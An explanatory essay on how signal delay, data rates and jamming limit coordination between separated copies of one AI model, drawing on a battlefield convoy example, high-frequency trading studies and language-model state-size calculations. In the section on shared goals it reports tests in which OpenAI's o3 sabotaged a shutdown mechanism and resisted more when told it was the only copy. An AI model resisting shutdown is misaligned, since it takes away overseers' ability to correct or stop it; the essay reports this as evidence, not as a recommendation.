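# Delay, bandwidth and jamming as limits on coordination between separated AI copies

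## What AI copies share and what must be sent between them

Coordination between AI copies means getting several running processes of one AI model to act toward a common purpose when each works from its own information. AI agents already work together in large groups. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, cites a developer's claim that its language model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Agents in one data centre can exchange messages over fast cables. In a war, they might run in vehicles, ships or bases hundreds of kilometres apart, over radio links that an opponent is trying to cut. Human units in that position act on old and partial reports. Whether copies of one AI must do the same depends first on what they have in common before they exchange any messages.

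### One set of weights, many contexts

A stored language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterward. An instance, or copy, is one running process that uses those weights, and an operator can start thousands from the same file. Each instance has its own context, made up of the text, images and other input it has received so far, along with its own earlier output. The instance uses its context to compute an internal state, which consists of activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) and the KV cache (stored attention values that let it produce each new word without reprocessing the whole context).

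An instance draws its next output from a probability distribution π_θ( · | C), where θ is its weights and C is its context. This rule from input to action is its policy. Two copies have the same θ and therefore the same policy. In *Context as a Resource*, a preprint on running many software agents from one model, Tian, Hu and Du (2026) conclude that any difference in what two copies can do comes only from the tokens in their contexts. Tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads and writes.

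Suppose an operator duplicates a running instance, including its context, to make copies A and B. Both start with the same context C₀. A then receives observations o_A and B receives o_B, so their contexts become C₀ + o_A and C₀ + o_B. Because they apply the same policy to different inputs, they generally produce different outputs. Each output joins the context from which the instance computes the next one, so the copies diverge further. If A reads an alarming report and writes down a conclusion, everything A writes afterwards builds on that conclusion, while B has neither the report nor the conclusion. Even copies with the same input drift apart, because language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, unless the operator turns off the randomness or gives both copies the same random numbers.

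The operator chooses how much A and B have in common at first. Arbel and colleagues list the options: copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), or the entire conversation so far.

Suppose A and B are now 300 km apart in a war, each running on a computer in its own command vehicle. Both started at six in the morning from the same instance, which had read the orders, the maps and the night's reports. B is due to send a supply convoy over a bridge at ten. At 9.40, A's camera shows the bridge collapsing. This changes nothing in B, because the collapse is only in A's context and the weights they share have not changed since training months ago.

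### The claim that copies would coordinate far better than people

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses emulations, hypothetical software models that reproduce the working of a human brain. Every copy of a saved emulation would begin with the saved version's motives and loyalties. Its makers could test that version exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting the software directly, and then run as many copies as they liked. Because experience might still change a copy's values, members of such a group would consent to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies of the saved version. Shulman called these groups superorganisms because their members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and thought that one superorganism could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all shared the same ideology.

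Resetting a copy to an earlier state keeps it loyal but also erases what it has learned since. If B is restarted at 9.45 from the state saved at six o'clock, it has exactly A's goals, but its context still describes the bridge as standing. For longer jobs, Shulman proposed taking a new snapshot once a copy has the information the task needs. This works well inside one building, but in the war a snapshot of A must first reach B's vehicle.

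Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gave two reasons to expect copies to cooperate better than humans do. First, the economist Mancur Olson had shown that large groups of self-interested people struggle to obtain even things they all want, because each member's contribution makes a negligible difference and each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Identical minds built without self-interest would not have this temptation, so the group would not need to police its members. Second, people misunderstand one another partly because they attach somewhat different concepts to the same word. Two copies would have very similar concepts, so they should misunderstand each other less. Sotala cautioned that most of the advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and that emulated humans might cooperate no better than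 living ones.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways AI copies could coordinate better than humans, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The first, "goal coordination", involves a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. It would avoid the inefficiency that human groups suffer because their members never want quite the same thing. The second is "memory sharing", in which a billion copies could synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour. Bostrom also calculated how large a thinking system can be if any two of its parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. The limit is about a tenth of a cubic metre with nerve fibres and about the size of a dwarf planet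 with optical signals. A and B would fit easily inside the optical limit. But the calculation covers only signal speed, and Bostrom takes a working connection for granted both there and in the hourly synchronisation.

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes a way of sharing knowledge that people have no counterpart to. Thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and work out how it would change their weights. They then exchange these changes and all apply the average, so every copy's weights reflect all the data. Training on many machines already works this way, which supports the claim. However, the copies must send the changes to one another, and in the plain version of the method the list of changes is as long as the list of weights. That is far more data than a short message such as "the bridge is down".

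The boldest version is by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Patel pictures a Google run by "mega-Sundar", an AI counterpart of its chief executive Sundar Pichai, which keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they have learned. The copies communicate through latent representations, the network's internal numbers, instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In this firm, knowledge spreads instantly and without loss. Patel gave only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way. The assumption that matters here is that an AI manager's bandwidth is limited only by the number of chips it runs on. That is plausible for a firm that owns its data centres and the cables between them, but A and B could have unlimited chips and still be unable to send a sentence over a jammed 300 km radio link.

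The opposing view is that even identical copies will behave much like separated human units once an opponent is fighting them. Reports take time to arrive, the opponent works to delay or block them, and each copy observes only its own surroundings. If this is right, B's decision about the convoy can be no better than B's latest information, and sharing A's weights does not make that information any newer.

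### Shared goals, shared plan, shared facts

Much of the disagreement arises because "coordination" can mean having the same goals, the same plan or the same current facts. Copies A and B can have any of these without the others.

Copies have the same weights, and so the same dispositions from training, which makes them more likely to share goals but does not guarantee it. Arbel and colleagues point to indexical goals, which count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If A and B receive the same order, to keep their own vehicle safe, they may end up competing for the only air-defence battery in the area. An order to keep both vehicles safe avoids this particular conflict.

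It is unclear how today's models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown, resistance rose in the models that had already shown some. Arbel and colleagues read this as a hint that some models extend their self-concern to their copies. The evidence is thin, because either the lack of other copies or the permanence of the shutdown could have caused the rise. There may also be no single right answer about where one AI ends. According to *The Artificial Self* (2026), there are many coherent places to draw the line, including the instance, the model and the persona (the character that a model presents).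 Whether A would count the loss of B as a loss to itself depends on which line A's behaviour follows.

Copies that agree perfectly on goals may still coordinate less well than Shulman hoped. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that shared values are only one of many influences on coordination, and that perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. He noted that organisms, families, firms and nations all have a much stronger common purpose on small scales than on large ones, which suggests that keeping values aligned is difficult. Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may also drift in their values, and copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge back into one mind. Hanson did concede that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would agree on values more easily, and so would coordinate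 "a bit better". Language models with frozen weights are less prone to drift than emulations because A's experiences in the field don't change its weights, though A's context can still make it behave differently from B.

A shared plan means that A and B have matching ideas of who does what, and when. Two human officers get one by meeting beforehand, while A and B get theirs from the context they both started with. Unlike the officers, A and B also have the same policy, so A can estimate what B will do in a situation by considering what it would do itself. Identical policies can solve some coordination problems this way without any messages. At 9.40, A can predict with some confidence that B, unaware of the collapse, will send the convoy at ten. The prediction doesn't stop the convoy, but it lets A act around the mistake, for instance by sending its own troops to halt the trucks short of the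 river. A stranger in A's place would have less reason to trust the prediction. Even so, it is only as good as A's guess about B's context. If B's own scouts reported the collapse at 9.50 and B has already changed the route, A's troops are waiting on the wrong road.

There is no such substitute for current facts. B can learn that the bridge is down from a message sent over a link or from its own view of the bridge.

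An experiment by Tian and colleagues shows that AI copies can fail to coordinate even without an enemy interfering. Their agents ran on one model with frozen weights and worked in parallel on the same codebase, each in a private copy where it could not see the others' edits. When two agents' tasks touched the same parts of the code, 90% of the pairs passed their tests in the private copies, but an average of 33.3% over three runs passed after the researchers merged the changes. When the tasks touched different parts, 80% still passed after merging. The agents had the same kind of task and no conflict of interest, and the work failed because neither knew what the other had just changed. Adding a trial merge, in which an agent sees its sibling's intentions and edits before anything becomes final, raised the figure for overlapping tasks to 63.3%. The sample was small, with only ten overlapping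 pairs in each run, and merging code is very different from moving convoys. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that being identical is enough for copies to coordinate.

The same experiments also partly support the proponents. When a coordinating instance summarised a task in prose for a worker instance, details were lost, whereas an instance with the same weights can continue from the original context without rewording it. Two human officers cannot do that. But a single large shared context also has drawbacks. When one context held every task, the system completed 74.5% of ordinary coding tasks but only 33.3% of those where an unrelated request had included an instruction not to modify any code, because the system applied that instruction to the coding task too. Even a perfect link could therefore make B worse at its own job if it copied everything A had seen into B's context.

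### The link between A and B

Four terms describe what can go wrong when A sends B a message. Latency, or delay, is the time between sending a message and its arrival. Over 300 km it cannot fall below about a thousandth of a second, the time light takes to travel that far. Data rate is the number of bits per second that a link carries. At 1,000 bits per second, a report of 30,000 bits takes half a minute to send, however short the latency. Jamming is the transmission of interference so that a receiver cannot recover the wanted signal. Link-denied describes conditions in which communication is cut or unreliable because of jamming, hills, damaged equipment or an order to keep radio silence. If B is link-denied from 9.30 and faces a convoy with its engines running at ten o'clock, it has only the context it started with at six, the messages that arrived before 9.30 and the view from its own sensors.

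## Light-speed delay and the example of high-frequency trading

Better equipment can raise a link's data rate, and a stronger transmitter can sometimes overpower a jammer. But latency has a minimum that no equipment can lower, because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum. Quantum entanglement does not remove this limit, since measurements on entangled particles give correlated results at any distance but carry no message. The limit hardly matters for A and B, which are 300 km apart with a convoy due to leave in twenty minutes. It matters a great deal in stock trading, where researchers have measured its effect on machines most closely.

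### How long a signal takes

The shortest possible delay d over a path of length L is

d = L / v

where v is the speed of the signal. Light and radio waves cover about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and almost as much in air, which comes to 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) per kilometre. Light in a glass fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed and needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre. The last column of the table shows how many tokens a language model would write during the radio delay if it wrote 100 a second.

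| Path | Length | Radio or laser, one way | Fibre, one way | Tokens written meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 300 km | 1 ms | 1.5 ms | 0.1 |
| London to New York | 5,570 km | 19 ms | 28 ms | 2 |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 ms | 100 ms | 7 |
| Up to a geostationary satellite and down | 71,600 km | 240 ms | – | 24 |
| Earth to Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 s | – | 130 |
| Earth to Mars, closest | 55 million km | 3 min | – | 18,000 |
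| Earth to Mars, farthest | 400 million km | 22 min | – | 130,000 |

Real links are slower than this. Cables bend around obstacles, and each relay takes time to receive a message before sending it on. A geostationary satellite stays about 35,800 km above one point on the equator, so a message has to travel that far up and back down even if A and B are close together. Satellites in low orbits avoid most of that detour. Underwater links are much slower because radio fades quickly in water, so vehicles signal with sound. At about 1.5 km per second, sound takes more than three minutes to travel 300 km.

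### Delay compared with decision time

Whether a delay of one millisecond matters depends on how soon a copy has to act. Let T be the time a copy has between seeing something and acting on it. Light travels a distance cT in that time (c is the speed of light), which is 300,000 km if T is one second, 3,000 km if T is 10 milliseconds and 3 km if T is 10 microseconds. Copies within that distance of each other can warn each other before they act. If they also need a reply, the distance halves.

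T depends partly on how fast the copy can think. At 100 tokens a second, a model could write five tokens during a delay of 50 milliseconds. Speeds vary a lot between models, and some specialised chips run models ten or more times faster than this, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. A copy that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each decision takes three seconds at 100 tokens a second, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back. The model would have to write 300,000 tokens a second to finish that reasoning in the one millisecond a signal takes to travel between A and B. For today's language models, the signal's travel time is a small part of the wait almost anywhere on Earth.

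Delay adds up in long conversations because every exchange takes a full round trip. Ten questions and answers add 20 milliseconds over the 300 km radio link and nearly five seconds over a geostationary satellite. Copies on such a satellite link therefore do better to send everything in one long message than to exchange many short ones.

The situation also sets a deadline, however fast the copy is. A jet flying at 300 metres per second moves 30 centimetres while a signal crosses directly from A to B, but 72 metres while the signal goes up to the satellite and down. If A tracked the jet and B steered an interceptor towards it using only A's reports over the satellite, B would aim well behind the target unless it worked out where the jet had gone in the meantime. In the convoy example, B has twenty minutes, and a direct signal from A uses up less than a millionth of that. On Mars, a reply from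 Earth takes between six and 44 minutes, so the rovers there do some of their own steering.

### Minds that run much faster than people

Future AI may think far faster than people do, and several writers have worked out what distance would then mean. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, used the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time)

where the time is one basic step of the system, such as a tick of a computer's clock. If S is about 1, a signal crosses the whole system in one step. If S is large, the parts go through many steps while they wait for each other. In a human brain signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second and a nerve cell's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1.

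Sandberg then applied the ratio to imaginary giant computers, including a "Jupiter brain", a solid computer with a radius of 9,000 km, about 1.4 times the Earth's. Light travels that far in 0.03 seconds, which a person would hardly notice. But the computer's switches flip in about a trillionth of a second, so S is about 40 billion, and only components within about 0.3 millimetres of each other could exchange a signal in a single step. Sandberg's other designs show more clearly that S depends on processing speed as well as size. In a swarm of computers surrounding the Sun, signals would take 660 seconds on average and S would be about 7 × 10¹⁴. A 100 km ball of matter as dense as an atomic nucleus would have a much larger S, about 3 × 10²⁰, because nuclear reactions are much faster than electronic switches.

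People live with a milder version of the problem. The mind as a whole needs hundreds of milliseconds to act, yet a person can catch a falling cup. Sandberg explains that fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most of the task, and slower, higher-level ones step in only to adjust them. More layers of this kind might allow much larger minds. Sandberg estimates that a mind like ours, running at normal speed, could spread over at most 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post on Sandberg's blog, describes the same arrangement for whole civilisations, whose parts stay synchronised internally and exchange messages on slower timescales. Armies already do something similar when a company commander fights the day's battle and the general staff plans the month.

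Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applied the idea to emulations like those in Shulman's superorganisms. Hanson estimated that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, so emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 km of each other. A signal travels 15 km and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would experience as a tenth of a second, about as fast as a person can react. If A and B ran at that speed, each would experience a two-second wait for every answer. At a million times human speed, the wait would feel longer than half an hour.

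*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an article by the space advocate Keith Henson, carried this furthest. Henson, whose name is easy to confuse with Hanson's, argued that a mind cannot be "of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation, and that the same goes for a culture. Taking two seconds as the longest pause people tolerate in conversation, he worked out that minds running a million times faster than ours would have to live within 300 metres of each other. He expected civilisation to break up into many small, dense settlements, each with perhaps 28 million inhabitants, and pointed to the Roman Empire, which in his view fell apart partly because its communications failed. (Henson put the round trip to the other side of the Earth at three days of such a mind's time. At the speed of light along the surface it would be about a day and a half, which doesn't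 hurt the argument.)

Hanson disagreed in *Henson On Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that running a million times faster should cost about a million times as much, so few emulations could afford it. He also argued that the distance over which people can chat without delay has never mattered much to the size of cultures. People built integrated cultures when letters took weeks, and many separate cultures remain now that anyone can phone anyone. Hanson expected some groups to form at the scale of easy conversation, with important dealings at larger scales too. This seems right about cultures, which can tolerate slow communication, but it is less reassuring for units in a battle, which may need a message to arrive before an attack.

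A commenter on the LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* called it unfounded anthropomorphism to think a fast mind would find waiting unbearable. An AI need not get impatient, the commenter argued, and the real question is whether waiting is worthwhile in the end. This is a good objection, because a long silence does harm only if something happens during it that the waiting copy needed to know. Speeding up B a thousandfold would give B a thousand times as long to study its six o'clock map, but news of the bridge would reach it no sooner.

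The same commenter claimed, more boldly, that trading machines already decide so fast that they cannot usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away. Market records show that this is overstated.

### The race from Chicago to New Jersey

High-frequency trading is computerised trading in which a program holds what it buys for a very short time, often less than a second. Its best-studied route runs between data centres in Aurora, near Chicago, and others in New Jersey. In Aurora, traders buy and sell futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A future is a contract whose value follows the expected level of the index. In New Jersey, they buy and sell the companies' shares and SPY, a fund that tracks the index. The futures price usually moves first, so a program in New Jersey that receives the Chicago price early can predict which way the fund's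 price will move.

Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how long a change in the futures price in Chicago took to affect trading in SPY in New Jersey. They collected exchange records for 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, with times set by the clocks of GPS satellites. For each change in the futures price, they looked at what happened to SPY in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after, then averaged over the thousands of price changes in a day. On one typical day in February 2012, the response was strong in the seventh millisecond after a rise in Chicago, when traders on average withdrew or bought about 400 shares that had been on offer and added bids for about 400 more. About a fifth of all trading in SPY was a direct response to the futures price.

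The two sites are 1,179 km apart, so light needs at least 3.93 milliseconds to travel between them. In April 2010, prices in New Jersey could respond after 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds over the quickest fibre route. That August the company Spread Networks opened a shorter fibre line, at a reported cost of about $300 million, which cut the delay to about 6.65 milliseconds. Microwave radio later reduced the delay further, because signals travel faster through air than through glass and because towers can send them along a straighter line, over lakes and other places where laying cable is hard. Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed fifteen microwave networks from public licence records and estimated their delays at 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds.

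The Earth's curvature limits a microwave beam between towers up to 100 metres high to about 70 km, so the route needs at least twenty hops. Most radios sold in 2010 added tens to thousands of microseconds at each hop, which could wipe out the whole advantage over fibre. Much of that delay came from making the link reliable. A radio that corrects errors has to collect a block of data before it can check it, and it often shuffles the data so that a burst of interference doesn't destroy a whole block. Engineers who wanted speed removed some of this protection, which left the links more exposed to rain and other disturbances. Building a network that almost never fails means accepting lower data rates and longer delays.

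Laughlin and colleagues estimated that all these improvements cost more than $500 million, including five years of operation. They cut the delay by about three milliseconds. Laughlin and colleagues expected the best route to reach about 4.03 milliseconds eventually, a tenth of a millisecond above the light-speed limit, and noted that even a beam sent straight through the Earth would save only three microseconds more. Sandberg quotes the network engineer David Clark as saying that money can cure bandwidth problems, but for latency "you can't bribe God".

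From late 2011 on, some trades in New Jersey followed price changes in Chicago by less than 3.93 milliseconds, too soon for any message to have caused them. This happened more often than chance would explain. Laughlin and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Programs in New Jersey may have learned to predict the next price change in Chicago, for instance from the balance of offers to buy and sell there. Or firms may have sent prearranged orders to both places, timed by GPS to arrive together. The data are not enough to show which is right. Either way, the machines in New Jersey needed no message from Chicago, much as A can guess that B will send the convoy at ten.

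These measurements are now more than a decade old. By 2021 traders were measuring time in microseconds or even billionths of a second, and dedicated satellite links reportedly connected markets in North America, Europe and Asia. The light-speed minimum of 3.93 milliseconds has not changed.

### Latency arbitrage

Traders pay for these links because of latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, define it as a chance for profit so mechanical and obvious that taking it is mainly a contest of speed. The target is usually a stale quote, an offer that someone made before the latest news and has not yet withdrawn.

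In an example with invented numbers, a firm in New Jersey offers to sell 1,000 SPY shares at $500.01. At time zero, a large order in Chicago pushes up the futures price, so SPY should now be worth about $500.10. The news reaches a rival in New Jersey by microwave after 4.2 milliseconds and the firm by fibre after 6.65 milliseconds. In the 2.45 milliseconds between, the rival buys all 1,000 shares at $500.01, and it gains about $90 once other prices catch up. The firm's order to cancel arrives too late, so the firm loses about $90. The news was public, and the rival profited by receiving it sooner.

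If the firm now rents the same microwave link, the race gets closer but doesn't end, because an exchange handles messages one at a time. When several traders react to the same news with the same equipment, one still comes first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that prices which move together on human timescales stop doing so at very short intervals, and that the resulting price gaps keep opening up. According to a summary of their work by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the median chance for profit in the futures and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. It was worth about as much in 2011 as in 2005. The 7 milliseconds are close to the fibre delay from Chicago in those years. Faster machines had left almost no time for anyone else to react, and the profit went to whoever was fastest.

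Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, which change nothing, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, including messages about failed orders. There were 2.2 billion messages, according to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper. The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels 1.5 to 3 km in that time, so a program a few kilometres further from the exchange than its rivals would lose most of these races even if it were better in other ways. In about 4% of races, the exchange's computers processed the messages in the wrong order because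 their random delays were as large as the margin.

Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these companies. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total at around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Six firms took part in the great majority of races and won 82% of them. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) points out that arbitrage also helps markets run more efficiently, although it too describes an arms race among the sellers of fast links. Budish and colleagues think the race is waste. To end it, they would have the exchange collect orders for a short interval, a tenth of a second in their 2015 version, and then settle them all at one price instead of handling them one by one. Being five microseconds faster would then almost never matter, because nearly every order would arrive well inside the same interval.

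### Where the programs sit

Trading firms need the link, but their programs don't wait for it to deliver news before acting. The programs run on servers inside or next to each exchange, where they receive local prices within microseconds. News from the other city arrives a few milliseconds later and becomes one more input. In effect, a firm gives the programs a common plan and lets each act on the information it has.

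Another option is to put a single program between the exchanges. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, calculated the best place for one. Suppose the same share trades in London and Paris, 1.1 milliseconds apart at the speed of light, and the two prices drift apart. A program on the line between them receives both prices, then sends an order to buy in one city and an order to sell in the other. In their simplest case, the best place is the midpoint, shifted towards the exchange whose prices return to normal faster, because price information from there goes out of date sooner. If Paris prices recover twice as fast as London prices, the best place is two thirds of the way from London to Paris. When they applied the formula to all pairs of 52 large exchanges, many of the best places were in the middle of the ocean.

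They also noticed that the two ends could do the middle program's job themselves, which bears directly on AI copies. A program exactly halfway between London and Paris is 0.55 milliseconds from each. It receives both cities' time-zero prices at 0.55 milliseconds and decides, and its orders reach both cities at 1.1 milliseconds. By then, London has received the time-zero Paris price directly, and Paris has received the London price. A copy of the program in each city, using the same rule and the same two prices, would reach the same decision at the same moment. The two copies would act together as well as if they had a coordinator.

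A and B could use this method by sending each other every report and, at each full minute, deciding only on the basis of reports at least a minute old. Human officers can follow the same rule, but two officers may judge the same reports differently. Copies that run with the same random numbers and the same input should reach the same decision, provided that each keeps its private observations out of the calculation. The method requires both to ignore their newest information, which may be the most important. It also depends on every report getting through. If A's report of the collapse is lost, A and B will go on calculating from different lists, unaware that they no longer agree.

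Wissner-Gross and Freer saw a related difficulty in trading. A pair of programs trading in two cities may at any moment have bought heavily in one and sold heavily in the other, and neither exchange can check in time that the two positions balance. The trader could reassure the exchanges by publishing the whole strategy in advance, but then could not adapt it to local events. A single program located between the exchanges, by contrast, can prove that it has sent both orders. Units that are out of touch always face the same choice between following a plan that others can rely on and being free to react to local events.

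Their other result concerns a line of trading centres between two distant ones, each of which keeps adjusting its price towards its neighbours' latest prices. In their model, sudden price changes died out before reaching the next centre, and slow changes moved along the line at a small fraction of the speed of light. The result is mathematical and assumes idealised traders, and nobody has observed it in a market. But it suggests that information can travel far more slowly than the wires allow when it passes through a chain of intermediaries that each act on a report and pass on only their adjusted view.

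The markets show that machines with fast reactions work best when each acts on its own data and treats distant news as late, but there are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to war. Rain and broken equipment interrupt trading links, but rivals don't try to cut them. They compete by being faster, and the law protects everyone's towers. Laughlin and colleagues could trace fifteen networks tower by tower from public records, which an enemy in a war could use as a list of targets. Mistakes also matter less in trading than they would for B, which has only one convoy and cannot try again. Winners lost money within a second in about a fifth of the London races, but this hardly mattered because the next race was a minute away.

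The messages are simple too. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that the Chicago news behind the SPY trades carried about one bit per second over the trading day, roughly the speed of Thomas Edison's stock ticker. A trading program needs to know little more than whether the price went up or down. A message almost as short, saying that the bridge is down, would be useful to B, but only because A already knows which fact matters to B.

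## How much of an AI's state has to be transmitted

How much data copy A must send to bring copy B up to date depends on what B can work out for itself. Everything A has learned since they separated is stored in billions of numbers inside A's computer, so the update seems to require far more data than the roughly one bit per second that a trading program in New Jersey needs from Chicago.

### What a link can carry

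Every link has a maximum data rate, which the mathematician Claude Shannon derived in 1948:

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

A link can carry messages almost without errors at a rate of up to C = W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where W is the width of the radio band in hertz, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise there. For a channel 25,000 hertz wide, a common width for military voice radio, and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 25,000 × log₂(101), or about 166,000 bits per second. Doubling the transmitter's power raises the limit only to about 191,000, because the power is inside the logarithm. A band of 20 million hertz with the same signal-to-noise ratio could carry 133 million bits per second.

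The noise, N, includes whatever an opponent transmits on the same frequencies. If a jammer makes the noise ten times stronger than the signal, the 25,000-hertz channel can carry at most 3,400 bits per second. Radios built to resist jamming have lower data rates as a result.

Real links stay below the limit. One colour of light in a modern optical fibre carries 400 billion bits per second. A small satellite terminal sends perhaps 15 million bits per second, a modern army data radio around one million, an older combat radio 16,000 and a long-range shortwave radio 2,400. These figures are rounded, and actual rates vary a lot with distance, terrain and the number of users sharing a channel.

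### Sending the input instead of the state

Most of a language model's internal state is its KV cache. For every token in the context, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its key-value heads. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model with a published design, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The state for one token is therefore

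80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

A context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, produces 33 gigabytes of state. Sending it at one million bits per second would take three days.

But A only needs to send the text. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them, and the whole context comes to 1.7 million bits, which A can send in 1.7 seconds. B then runs the tokens through the same weights and arrives at nearly the same state. The text and the weights determine the whole state, even though it is about 150,000 times larger than the text. This is an advantage of being copies, since two human officers can exchange every document they have read without ending up in the same state of mind.

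A can send even less because B already has the orders, maps and reports that both read before six o'clock. If A has taken in 20,000 tokens since then, it needs to send only 340,000 bits. But each copy adds the other's tokens after its own, and the same text in a different order produces a different state. To reach identical states, A and B also have to agree on an order.

Newer models have much smaller states. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites a common design with 8 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits and reports that its own cache is about 2% of that size for a million-token context. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than the company's first model. Many of its layers reuse keys and values that an earlier layer stored, and it keeps the numbers at about 4 bits each. It also keeps a more detailed state for a short stretch of recent text, but this does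 not grow with the context. Even so, 890 bytes is about 400 times the size of a 17-bit token number. The table shows how long different links would take to carry a context of 100,000 tokens.

| Link | Bits per second | Token numbers | State, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | State, 80-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, one colour | 400 billion | 4 microseconds | 2 ms | 0.7 s |
| Satellite terminal, sending | 15 million | 0.1 s | 47 s | 5 hours |
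| Modern army data radio | 1 million | 1.7 s | 12 min | 3 days |
| Older combat radio | 16,000 | 1.8 min | 12 hours | 6 months |
| Shortwave radio | 2,400 | 12 min | 3.4 days | 3.5 years |

Recomputing the state takes time as well. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that eight Nvidia H200 chips running an internal model with a trillion weights processed 128,000 tokens in 7.4 seconds and produced 2.4 gigabytes of state. Dividing the size by the time gives a break-even link speed of 2.6 billion bits per second. On a faster link, B would get the state sooner by receiving it than by recomputing it. For MiniMax-M2.5, which stores a much larger state, the break-even speed was about 60 billion bits per second. If B's vehicle has a tenth of the computing power, recomputing takes over a minute and the first model's break-even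 speed falls to 260 million bits per second, which is still far more than an army radio carries.

The eight chips draw several kilowatts. A generator on a truck can supply that, but a small drone can't, so a drone would have to run a smaller model. That model would not be a copy of A and could not rebuild A's state from the text.

Copies can also compress their messages unusually well because they share a model that predicts each next token. A only has to send the information B needs to identify the actual token given the prediction. For ordinary prose, a strong model reduces the message from 17 bits per token to around 3. But A and B must compute exactly the same predictions, or B will decode nonsense.

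### Why the recomputed state is not identical

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. On chips that do thousands of additions at once, that order can vary with the type of hardware or the number of requests being processed together. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied. After the researchers rewrote the affected operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

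Some systems deliberately accept small differences in the rebuilt state. When *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* rebuilds its state for recent text, it reprocesses only one window of recent tokens, although an exact result would require one window for every layer. Its developers found that this barely reduced the quality of its answers.

For most purposes, such as learning that the bridge is down, B doesn't need an exact replica of A's state. Small differences between their states matter when A and B have agreed to act on the same reports without consulting each other, because they can change a close decision. Running the same software on the same hardware with the same batch size avoids most of these differences. The copies can also use the language model only to read the reports, then decide by a simple fixed rule, such as "if the bridge is down, take the northern road".

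### What B cannot recompute

Text takes few bits to send, and B has the weights to process it. A's camera feed takes far more, and B can't predict it from the weights. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits per second. Ordinary compression reduces that to around 5 million, still five times what the army data radio carries.

Images cannot be sent as short token numbers either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* converts each image into a series of long lists of numbers rather than entries from a fixed vocabulary, and B can reproduce these lists only if it has the image. An image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, about the largest the model handles, takes two or three million bits at normal compression, more than the 100,000 tokens of text. Radar, sonar and laser scanner data have the same problem. Over a low-bandwidth link, A has to send a cropped image or a description, and B does not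 receive whatever A left out.

Changes to the weights are larger still. With the averaging method Hinton describes, a copy of a model with 70 billion 2-byte weights has to send 140 gigabytes. That takes 13 days at one million bits per second, and ordinary training repeats the exchange at every step.

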